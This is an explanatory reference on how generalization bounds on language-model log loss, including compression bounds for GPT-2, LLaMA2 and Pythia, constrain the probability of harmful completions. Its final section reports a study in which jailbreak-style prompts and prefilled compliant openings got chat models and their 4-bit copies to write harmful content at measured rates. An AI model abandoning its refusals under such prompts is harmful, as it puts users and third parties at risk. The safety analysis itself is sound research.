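# What generalization bounds on language-model log loss imply about specific behaviors

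## Log loss, the entropy of text, and what a generalization bound is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. Developers train the network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text. A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the network's average prediction error on text it did not see in training. People who worry about harmful outputs want a limit on the probability that a model writes a dangerous completion in a particular situation. Both quantities come from the same next-token probabilities, so we ought to be able to learn something about the second from a limit on the first, but how much depends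 on what the error measures.

### Scoring one prediction

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "sugar", "salt", "flour" and "lye", and the context is "Add a spoonful of". The context is the text before the token being predicted, including any user prompt. The text source is a collection of recipes, some for cakes and many for soap. P denotes the source's probabilities for the next token, and Q denotes the model's. The log loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

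| Next token | Text, P | Model, Q | Loss if it comes next | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.500 |
| salt | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.750 |
| flour | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.250 |
| lye | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.375 |

The average loss, weighted by how often each token occurs, is 1.875 bits. Uniform guessing, with probability 1/4 on each token, would always give a loss of 2 bits, so this model has learned a little. It gives salt too little probability and flour too much.

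Even a predictor that matched P exactly would have a loss of 1 bit on sugar, 2 on salt, and 3 each on flour and lye, which averages 1.75 bits. This average is the entropy of the text, the lowest log loss any predictor could reach. It is above zero because recipes do not all continue in the same way. The remaining 0.125 bits of the model's loss are its excess loss.

The split is exact, and it takes one line to prove. Since log 1/Q(y) equals log 1/P(y) plus log P(y)/Q(y), averaging over tokens y from the text source gives

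expected log loss = Σ P(y) log 1/P(y) + Σ P(y) log P(y)/Q(y) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

The first sum, H(P), is the entropy. The second is the excess loss, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the text distribution P to the model Q. Individual terms in the second sum can be negative. Salt contributes a quarter of a bit in the table, and flour contributes minus an eighth. The total cannot be negative, because the average of log Q/P is at most the logarithm of the average of Q/P, and the average of Q/P is at most 1. The total is zero only when Q and P agree.

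Both sums weight each token by its probability under the source, P, and not by its probability under the model. A token that the source almost never produces therefore has almost no weight, however often the model would produce it.

When there are many contexts, the loss is also averaged over them. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write it as the expected entropy of the next token, which they call irreducible, plus the expected divergence, which they call reducible. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already interpreted the loss curves of increasingly large models in terms of the intrinsic entropy of the data and the divergence between the true distribution and the model.

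### Whole texts, and the entropy nobody knows

A language model generates text one token at a time. In the standard setup, which Majumdar (2026) uses in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a model given a prompt defines a probability distribution over whole outputs. The probability of an output is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If three successive tokens had probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the sequence has probability 1/64 and a loss of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits, or 2 bits per token. Entropy and excess loss also add up along a sequence, so an average excess of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 200-token completion.

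Loss per token is higher for real text than in the four-token world. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, over 925 stories from Reddit and plotted each story's running total of token losses against its length. The fitted slope was 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) per token, which is the uncertainty of a choice among roughly thirteen equally likely tokens.

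Nobody can say exactly how much of the 2.56 is entropy, because nobody knows P. But the divergence in the identity cannot be negative, so any model's log loss is an upper limit on the entropy of the text. *LLMZip* (2023) converts log loss to a unit that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens, by dividing the bits per token by the average number of characters per token. At three to four characters a token, the Reddit figure comes to between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage, and *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for sequences of 100 letters.

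The true value may be much lower than these limits. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss of four models on web text at increasing context lengths. The loss of all four kept falling out to about 10,000 characters. They consider this consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character of long texts shrinks towards zero, although the decay is slower than the early data suggested. On poems, the loss did seem to level off.

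The most recent estimate of the entropy of text comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who scored models on web pages from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the models' training data. The lowest loss was 0.334 nats per byte (a byte is about one character of English), from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. They extrapolate an entropy of 0.317 from the way losses fall as models grow, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The best model's excess loss would then be between 0 and 0.074 nats per byte, or up to about a third of a nat per token at four to five bytes per token. The lower end is zero only because they capped the entropy range at the best loss achieved. They did this because the fit allowed entropies as high as 0.352, and a model had already achieved a lower loss than that.

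A bound on log loss limits the sum of the text's entropy and the model's excess loss, but only the excess loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the distribution of the text. Bounding the excess loss alone requires subtracting a lower bound on the entropy, and scoring text with models gives only upper bounds. An extrapolated estimate of the entropy is the best substitute so far, and it has the uncertainty just described.

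### From training loss to a bound

The training loss is the log loss averaged over the tokens of the training data, which is only a sample from a larger source of text. The population loss is the expected log loss on fresh text from the same source. The generalization gap is the population loss minus the training loss. It can be large because a network with enough parameters could memorize its training text, reaching a training loss near zero while doing badly on everything else. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) divide the population loss into the entropy of text, the amount by which the training loss exceeds that entropy, and the generalization gap. They note that the gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two parts for models that pass over their data only a few times.

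That is an observation about models people have trained and tested. A generalization bound is a proved statement, computable from the training data and the model, of the form

population loss ≤ training loss + penalty, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The penalty grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks as the training data grows.

The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the training data. If a thousand laboratories each collected their own training set from the same source, trained a model and computed the bound with δ = 0.01, the bound would be false for at most ten of them on average, because their samples happened to be unrepresentative. For any one laboratory, the bound is either true or false, and it stays that way no matter how many questions people later ask the model.

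A 99% bound does not mean that 99% of the model's outputs are acceptable. If half of the completions in the text source are harmful and a model reproduces the source perfectly, its excess loss is zero and the bound can hold for any δ, yet half of its outputs are harmful.

Choosing a smaller δ makes the bound more certain to hold and loosens it very little, but doesn't change how the model behaves. In the bounds of Finzi and colleagues, and in those from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024), δ enters the penalty only through log 1/δ, which is 4.6 nats for a failure chance of one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million. Finzi and colleagues' version divides this term by the number of training tokens, which makes it negligible.

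A true bound can also be too loose to be useful. Lotfi and colleagues call a bound vacuous when it is no better than random guessing, whose log loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 2 bits in the four-token example. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) puts this baseline at 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 17.97 for Google's Gemma-2B. The paper's bound for GPT-2 Small was vacuous at 20.11 bits with a calibration sample of 32,000, and non-vacuous at 14.84 bits with a sample of 200,000. The measured loss was 7.37 bits in both cases. A non-vacuous bound establishes that the model predicts unseen text better than chance, but it can still be twice the measured loss.

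### The harmful set

For a given context, let A be the set of completions that we count as harmful. Q(A) is the sum of the model's probabilities for the completions in A, so it is the chance that one completion sampled from the model in that context is harmful. P(A) is the same sum under the text source.

The sum matters because single completions have almost no probability. At 2.56 nats per token, a typical 100-token passage has a probability of around 10⁻¹¹¹, whether or not it is harmful. The set of completions that explain how to make a poison can have a sizeable Q(A) only because the instructions can be worded in so many ways. Which completions belong in A also depends on the context, since lye is a normal ingredient in a soap recipe but dangerous in a cake recipe. Choosing which completions to include takes judgment, but the mathematics works for any choice.

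In the four-token example, suppose someone is baking and let A contain only "lye". The model in the table has Q(A) = 1/8, the same as the text. Swapping its probabilities for flour and lye doubles Q(A) to 1/4 but leaves the log loss at 1.875 bits, because the two tokens are equally common in the source and the swap just exchanges their losses. The average loss therefore doesn't determine Q(A), but it does constrain it, since a model that put nearly all its probability on lye would have a high loss on every recipe that continued with another token. The rest of this reference is about how tightly a proved upper limit on a model's average log loss constrains Q(A) in a particular context.

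### Why the older bounds were vacuous

For a long time, the available bounds gave no usable limit on the loss of a large network, so they could not support conclusions about its specific behaviors. Classical learning theory measured the complexity of a whole family of models rather than of the one model that training selected. A common measure was the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) states that, for a family of VC dimension d and n training examples, the expected error exceeds the training error by at most a term of order √(d log n / n). Once d is larger than n, that term exceeds 1, and the bound is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

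Even small neural networks have too many parameters for a VC bound to be informative. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) points out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of parameters, so the bound needs about as many training examples as parameters. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first hidden layer are already too many.

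Rademacher complexity, a different measure, also failed to give a useful bound. It measures how well a family of models can fit labels chosen by coin flips. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that many networks fit randomly labeled training data perfectly, so their complexity is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is trivial. Yet the same kinds of network did well on new images when trained on the correct labels, so the explanation had to be a property of the particular solution that training found.

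Dziugaite and Roy looked for a large region of parameter settings around the trained network that all performed nearly as well, and used its size to prove upper bounds of 16 to 22% on the error rate for a two-class version of MNIST. Held-out images, the usual way to estimate error on new data, gave a bound of about 3%. The proof applied to a randomized version of the trained network that draws new weights each time it is used. Language models were even harder because, as Finzi and colleagues note, they have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The first non-vacuous bounds for them came only when Lotfi and colleagues found a way to compress the models drastically.

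## How compressing a model yields a bound on its token loss

A standard statistical result limits how far a model's average loss on a sample of text can be from its average loss on the whole source, provided the model was not fitted to that sample. Lotfi and colleagues turn this into a bound for trained models by making it hold for every possible model at once, with a penalty that depends on how many bits it takes to write the model down.

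### From one fixed model to all of them

Take a model h and m documents that come independently from the source, and suppose that the loss on any document must lie in an interval of width Δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how lucky the sample can be. The probability that the population loss exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for t, we get

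t = Δ √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With Δ = 18 bits, 10,000 documents and δ = 0.05, t is 0.22 bits. So testing a finished model on fresh documents gives a tight bound without compression.

The argument fails on the training documents, because training chose the model for its low loss on them. If a thousand people each flip a fair coin ten times, the luckiest will almost certainly get nine or ten heads. A low training loss could likewise be the luckiest result among a huge number of possible models.

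The proof gets around this with the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Before seeing the data, we give every possible model h a weight w(h), its prior, and we make sure that the weights add up to at most 1. Then we allow model h a failure probability of δ·w(h) instead of δ. The allowances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality

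population loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((ln 1/w(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m)

holds for every h together. It therefore holds for the model that training produced, and it doesn't matter how training found it.

The number of possible models does not appear in the formula. Unlike in a VC bound, a model with a large prior weight has a small penalty even if it belongs to a family that could memorize the data. But we have to choose the prior weights before seeing the data, so we need a reason to expect training to produce a model with a large prior weight.

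### Description length as the prior

Any code that writes models as strings of bits supplies suitable weights, provided that no model's string is the beginning of another's. Three models could have the strings 0, 10 and 11. If the weight of a model is 2 to the power of minus its string length, these three get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Kraft-McMillan inequality guarantees that such weights never add up to more than 1. The description length L(h) is the number of bits in the string for h, so ln 1/w(h) is L(h) ln 2, and the penalty becomes

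Δ √((L(h) ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2m).

Ideally L(h) would be the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. No algorithm can compute that in general, but the bound needs only an upper limit, and the length of any compressed file that reproduces the model provides one. The file must mark its own end, so that no file is the beginning of another. Finzi and colleagues calculate that this adds 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, or about 68 bits for a file of 14 billion bits.

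Anything we fix before seeing the data, such as the architecture, the decompression program and the random seed that generates the initial parameters, adds no bits to the model's description. Any choice made after looking at the data does add bits, though usually not many. Lotfi and colleagues tried six sizes of compressed model, two matrix ranks, three learning rates, eight amounts of smoothing and two levels of rounding. Specifying one of these 576 combinations takes about 9 bits.

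We can include a trained model in what we fix beforehand, if the data for the bound comes later. Lotfi and colleagues used this for fine-tuning, where training continues from an existing model on a new task, so they only had to describe the change to the model. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, where guessing gives a 50% error rate, they proved an error rate of at most 35% when they started from a pretrained GPT-2 and at most 72% when they started from random parameters.

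### Why the predictions need smoothing

Hoeffding's inequality needs a finite Δ, and log loss has no upper limit. A model that gives a token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a loss of 100 bits whenever that token appears, and one such event could spoil any average. Lotfi and colleagues deal with this by prediction smoothing. They replace the model's probability p for each next token with

(1 − α)p + α/V,

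where V is the vocabulary size and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α). No token can have a probability above 1 − α + α/V, so the loss also has a lowest possible value. The difference between the two limits is the range

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

More smoothing gives a smaller range but worse predictions. Finzi and colleagues' proof includes a simple limit on the damage: smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −log₂(1 − α + α/V). For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size for Meta's LLaMA2 models, the numbers are:

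| α | Range Δ (bits) | Most that smoothing can add to the loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.25 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 21.60 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 18.14 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 14.97 | 1.000 |

The penalty is proportional to Δ, so a model with a long description gets a tighter bound with more smoothing. Since α counts as part of the model's description, Lotfi and colleagues could pick its best value after training. The bound applies to the smoothed model, and the next section covers how much that differs from the model people use.

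### Documents as data points

Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent data points. The tokens in a document depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues took whole documents as the data points and defined the loss on a document as its total log loss divided by its length.

To keep the penalty small, the description must be very short relative to the number of documents. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so with α = 0.1 the range is 18.8 bits. For a penalty of no more than 3 bits, L can be at most 0.074 bits per document, or about one bit for every fourteen documents. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, which take up about 500 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

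Their method, SubLoRA, makes the description short enough. It starts from random initial parameters that a seed can regenerate. It then uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. Multiplying a short list of trainable numbers by a fixed random matrix gives the entries of the thin matrices, so only the short list needs describing. They tried lists of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers and rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 values. A list of 50,000 numbers with 11 possible values each fits into 173,000 bits, about 22 kilobytes, plus a small number of bits to record the values themselves.

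They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch in this form on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and got these results in bits per token:

| Model | Proved upper bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA without the short list | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Short list without LoRA | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

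The ordinary model predicts far better than the others but has by far the worst bound, 70.76 bits. That bound is uninformative because smoothing alone keeps the loss at or below 28.9 bits, even at the smallest α the researchers tried. They rounded and compressed the ordinary model's parameters after training, but the file was still much too long for the number of documents.

For SubLoRA, the bound of 12.12 bits is only 1.6 bits above the measured loss, so most of it reflects the model's poor predictions. The same paper also bounds how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong. That bound is 96.41%, which guarantees a correct guess for only 3.59% of tokens.

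Larger models had slightly better bounds, though all were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits for models with 354 to 849 million parameters. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models are more compressible. The difference is less than 0.2 bits, but the researchers had less computing power to tune the larger models, so the best achievable bounds for those models might be lower.

### Tokens as data points

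A corpus has far more tokens than documents, so a bound that treats tokens as its samples could allow a much longer description of the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound even though tokens are not independent.

For each token in the training text, the expected loss given the preceding context minus the actual loss is zero on average, whatever that context was. A running total of such differences is called a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where past rounds may influence the stakes but the next round is still fair. Azuma's inequality gives the same kind of bound for martingales as Hoeffding's inequality gives for sums of independent numbers. The weighted union bound then works as before, with m now the number of tokens.

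However, the theorem now bounds a slightly different quantity, the expected loss on a fresh next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text. The next section discusses what this quantity leaves out.

OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. A penalty of 3 bits allows one bit of description for every fourteen tokens, or about 660 million bits in total, which is more than 5 bits for each parameter of GPT-2 Small. That is enough for ordinary quantization, which rounds each parameter of a finished model to a few bits. The researchers no longer had to train the model in a special form, so they could compute bounds for models that other people had already trained and published.

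| Model | Text for the bound | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355M | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774M | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per parameter | Amber | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits | Amber | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits | Amber | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Amber is a collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and reference text. The figure of 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B is probably a mistake. The paper's full list of results gives 6.14 for that model and 6.40 for its chat version, and the error rates printed next to 6.39 are the chat version's. Either bound is far below the loss from random guessing.

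We can roughly reconstruct the 7B result. Seven billion parameters at 2 bits each make a description of 14 billion bits, or 9.7 billion nats. Dividing by twice 1.2 trillion tokens gives 0.0040, whose square root is 0.064. If α is 0.1, the value the researchers used in a comparison with simpler models, Δ is 18.14 bits and the penalty is about 1.2 bits. They also estimated the training loss from a sample of about 10,000 tokens, which adds another 0.2 bits by Hoeffding's inequality. Subtracting both from the bound of 4.28 bits leaves about 2.9 bits for the training loss, which fits the roughly 2.6 to 3 bits they plot for the LLaMA models.

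For the 70B model, the same calculation gives a penalty of 3.0 to 3.6 bits, depending on α. Larger LLaMA models have a lower training loss than smaller ones, but only by a few tenths of a bit, so the penalty for their longer description outweighs the improvement. For the same reason, rounding less severely doesn't help. At 4 bits per parameter, the bound rises from 4.28 to 4.49 for LLaMA2-7B and from 6.14 to 7.33 for LLaMA2-70B. A lower bound mostly reflects a better combination of a short file and a decent loss, and doesn't show that the model is a better predictor.

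GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits can be compared with bounds for Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows a given short sequence of tokens. A table that uses only the previous token has a bound of 10.5 bits. The bound rises to 15.3 with two previous tokens and 22.4 with four, because the tables become too large to describe compactly. GPT-2's bound instead falls as the context gets longer, from 11.1 bits with one previous token to 7.6 with 1,024. Token-pair statistics therefore can't reach 7.6 bits under the same method. But a SubLoRA model has a token-level bound of 10.49 bits, practically the same as the one-token table, so token pairs would be enough to account for its 5-bit improvement over guessing.

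The method also applies to data other than English text. For models of antibody sequences, which use a vocabulary of 29 symbols, the bounds range from 1.62 to 2.41 bits per symbol, compared with 4.86 for uniform random guessing. The models have 94 to 377 million parameters, and the smallest again has the best bound.

### Using how much the loss actually varies

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so the proof must allow for a loss that swings between almost zero and 18 bits at every token. As a result, the penalty contains a square root, Δ√(C/2), where C is the description length per training token in nats. For LLaMA2-7B on Amber, C is 0.008 and √(C/2) is 0.064, eight times as large. A penalty proportional to C would make the bound much tighter.

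Freedman's inequality, from 1975, uses the variance of the loss as well as its range. The variance it uses is that of the true text source, which nobody can compute. Finzi and colleagues proved a version in which every quantity comes from the training data and the model. The gap between population loss and training loss is at most

ΔC + Σ√C,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies. If Σ is small, the penalty is nearly proportional to C.

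The proof is short enough to sketch. For a given token, let X be the loss, X̄ its expected value given the context, and Y the loss we would expect if the next token came from the model itself. We can compute Y from the context alone, before seeing the token. Choose a positive number t below 1/Δ, and let a = t(Y − X) and μ = t(X̄ − Y), so that a + μ is t times the gap X̄ − X. Then define v(a) = a − ln(1 + a), which is close to a²/2 when a is small. The factor

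exp(a + μ − v(a))

simplifies to e^μ(1 + a). Given the context, a is −μ on average, so the factor's average is e^μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1.

Now multiply the factors of all the tokens together. The product behaves like the wealth of a gambler who never gets a favorable bet, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that such wealth ever reaches 1/ε to at most ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by t and by the number of tokens m gives

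average gap ≤ (1/t) [ln(1/ε)/m + average of v(t(Y − X))].

The last average plays the role of the variance. The best t depends on the data, so the researchers try a fixed grid of values and apply a union bound over them. With a thousand values, this adds ln 1000, about 7 nats, to a description length of billions of nats. The weighted union bound over models then applies as before.

They also found the best α with calculus instead of a search. It is approximately C/(1 + C), so a model with a longer description needs more smoothing. With this value, the certified model's population loss is at most the original model's training loss plus four terms. The paper illustrates their size for a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that someone has rounded to 3 bits per parameter, and twenty training tokens for every parameter, which makes C about 1/9:

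| Term | Source of the cost | Example (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Description length, multiplied by the loss of guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation of the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | Extra training loss after rounding the parameters | 0.10 |

The terms add up to about 1.8 nats. With a typical training loss of about 2 nats, the bound would be 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, compared with about 11 nats for uniform guessing. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of a particular model.

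The measurements use Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers picked versions trained on about twenty tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They rounded the parameters to 4 bits and set δ to 0.01. Rounding failed for the 12-billion-parameter model, so they dropped it, and for the two smallest models they had to interpolate between saved versions.

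The results appear as a plotted curve, without a list of values, and the bound falls as the models grow. The variation term Σ follows 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54) for N parameters. But at 4 bits per parameter and a constant twenty tokens per parameter, C is also constant, so C ln V and √(2C) add up to 2.0 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000, whatever the size of the model. The improvement with scale comes from the training loss and the two small terms.

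The inequality would tighten the bound much more for LLaMA2-7B, for which Amber supplies about 170 tokens per parameter. If Σ is about 0.3, as the Pythia formula suggests for a model of that size, the variation, smoothing and description terms total about 0.24 nats (a third of a bit), compared with a penalty of 1.2 bits from Azuma's inequality. This is only an estimate, but Σ contributes so little that its exact value hardly matters.

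Finzi and colleagues also argue that C should shrink with scale, although rounding alone doesn't show this. Suppose a sender transmits the training data one token at a time, encoding each token using the model's current predictions. The recipient trains an identical model along the way and ends up with both the data and the finished model. The total message length is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the length of the data encoded using the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token falls as the models and their data grow.

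At Pythia's sizes, this estimate is still larger than the size of the rounded parameters, and the fitted curves cross at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate also isn't a proven bound, because a valid bound on the size of the model's description would have to subtract a lower limit on the number of bits needed to send the data, and the number needed under the finished model is an upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't a strict lower bound. Their formula for how the gap shrinks with more data also assumes that the usual empirical law for training loss keeps holding. So the 4-bit Pythia bounds are proven, but the claim that the gap vanishes at large scale is an extrapolation.

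### Counting features instead of parameters

A 2026 paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, applies the union bound differently. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Both networks are fixed before the test data is used. The data determines only which features to keep, so the description has to specify a subset of the dictionary instead of billions of parameters.

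For Gemma-2B, the computed bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. The measured loss contributes 6.39 bits. It is that high partly because the test sequences are only 32 tokens long and because α is 0.5, which can add as much as one bit. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions adds 0.50 bits, and features missing from the chosen subset add 0.12. The penalty for choosing the subset adds 6.49, and a small sampling term makes up the rest. The total omits another small term, for estimating how often features are missing from the subset.

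The 6.49-bit penalty is much larger than it needs to be. The chosen subset has 15,985 of the 16,384 features, and the proof uses a general limit on the number of such subsets that is very loose when the subset includes nearly every feature. Counting the possible sets of 399 omitted features is equivalent, and it lowers the limit on the logarithm of the number of subsets from about 16,400 to about 1,900. This reduces the penalty to 2.2 bits and the bound to about 9.3. The same correction lowers the bound for GPT-2 Small from 14.86 to about 9.4.

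Gemma-2B came out in 2024, and none of the four papers computes a bound for a newer model.

The paper concedes that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. With the paper's 70,000 test sequences, the penalty would be less than a tenth of a bit. The same method can certify the average loss of any finished model on a fresh sample of text, even if the model's parameters are secret, as long as someone can obtain its token probabilities. The advantage of the compression bounds is that they start from the training text, so they help explain why a model that fits its training data also predicts new data.

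## Which model and which contexts the bound covers

A compression bound limits the average loss of one particular model over one particular collection of contexts. The certified model is the compressed and smoothed copy that the proof covers, and the deployed model is the one people use. The published bounds differ in both respects:

| Bound | Certified model | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, documents | GPT-2-style models trained in SubLoRA form, smoothed | New documents from the source of OpenWebText |
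| Lotfi and colleagues, tokens | Mainly GPT-2 and LLaMA models after rounding, smoothed | Contexts that occur in OpenWebText or Amber |
| Finzi and colleagues, tokens | Pythia models at 4 bits per parameter, smoothed | Contexts that occur in Pythia's training text |

### The certified model writes random tokens

Smoothing keeps the loss finite for the proof, but it also changes the text the model generates. Each token is drawn from the original model with probability 1 − α and uniformly from the whole vocabulary with probability α.

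In the bound of Finzi and colleagues, the best α is about C/(1 + C), where C is the description length per training token in nats. Their illustration has C near 1/9, so α is 1/10 and a 50-token reply contains five random tokens on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The same formula gives these values for models from the previous section:

| Model | C | α | 50-token replies with no random token |
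|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 3 bits per parameter | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Pythia, 4 bits | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits, on Amber | 0.008 | 0.008 | 67% |

The LLaMA2 row is hypothetical, because that model's published bound uses Azuma's inequality and a different way of choosing α. For the token-level bounds, Lotfi and colleagues added a small output layer that sets a separate α for each context, and tuned it after training to minimize the bound. How often their certified model outputs a random token therefore depends on the context.

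They also print a sample from their rounded GPT-2, a fluent passage of medical news. The sample probably came from the model without smoothing, since Finzi and colleagues say that earlier work used smoothing to construct the bounds and then evaluated the unsmoothed model.

Removing the smoothing can make a harmful completion much more likely. Each token keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its original probability, so a completion of n tokens keeps at least a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ. If every completion in the harmful set A has at most n tokens, adding them up gives

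Q(A) ≤ Q_smoothed(A) / (1 − α)ⁿ.

For α = 0.1 and n = 50, the divisor is 0.005. If the smoothed model were proven to write a harmful 50-token reply to some prompt in at most 0.1% of attempts, the unsmoothed model could still do so in up to 19%. With the hypothetical α for LLaMA2-7B, the unsmoothed model's probability could be at most 1.5 times the smoothed model's.

The certified model can also do harm that the original would not. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives every token a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻⁶. Over a million tokens of output, the random draws alone would produce "lye" about twice, whatever the contexts. This matters when a single token can do harm, for example if the model is choosing between "approve" and "reject". For a particular 50-token text, the minimum probability is about 10⁻²⁸⁵, which is too small to matter.

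The loss bound doesn't apply to the unsmoothed model, because that model's loss on a single token has no upper limit. Ordinary models do well on held-out text without smoothing, but we know this from testing them, not from the theorem.

### Compression can change behavior

The theorem of Finzi and colleagues bounds the population loss of only the rounded and smoothed copy, not the original model, even though the original's training loss appears in the theorem.

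How much the copy differs from the original depends on the method, and SubLoRA changes it the most. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their SubLoRA models often write ungrammatical text, and one sample begins "th he the startedt at its". A safety guarantee for such a model would be very weak evidence about the safety of an ordinary one, which can write usable instructions.

Rounding a finished model is much milder, but it can still remove some of what the model has learned. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on 984 number sequences generated by short arithmetic rules, and separately on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the parameters more coarsely, the model lost accuracy far sooner on the random sequences than on the structured ones. Random sequences can only be memorized, so a coarsely rounded copy may no longer reproduce a dangerous passage that the original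 can.

Rounding a model's weights can also change how often it refuses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with copies rounded to 4 bits. On 400 prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing, Llama-3.2-3B did what the prompt asked 45.0% of the time, and its 4-bit copy did so 34.8% of the time. An 8-bit copy showed no significant change.

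The copy hadn't become better at recognizing harm. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, although this comparison was exploratory. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, its 4-bit copy went on to write harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

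Meanwhile, the log loss changed little. Kaya measured it on the original Llama's own replies to 200 harmless prompts, and the 4-bit copy's loss was 0.038 nats per token higher than the original's. That is well below the 0.1 nats that Finzi and colleagues allow for rounding in their illustration, but it is an increase of nearly a fifth, because the original's loss was only 0.203 nats. Kaya got cleaner evidence from a version of Llama whose parameters had moved half as far towards their rounded values. Its loss rose by 0.005 nats, yet it complied 5.8 points less often.

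The size of the increase in loss did not predict the change in behavior either. The format that raised Qwen2.5-3B's loss the most, by 0.265 nats, left its rate of harmful replies almost unchanged. Kaya also perturbed the models with random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors. These raised refusal rates in some cases and lowered them in others, with an average change near zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse the change in behavior. So the change depends on the particular set of rounding errors, and we can't use a bound for one 4-bit copy to infer how another 4-bit copy of the same model behaves. This matters because, as Kaya notes, the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by third parties.

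The study is small, with one reply per prompt from each model. Another language model did most of the labeling, and it undercounted harmful replies where human labels were available. Kaya was the only human labeler.

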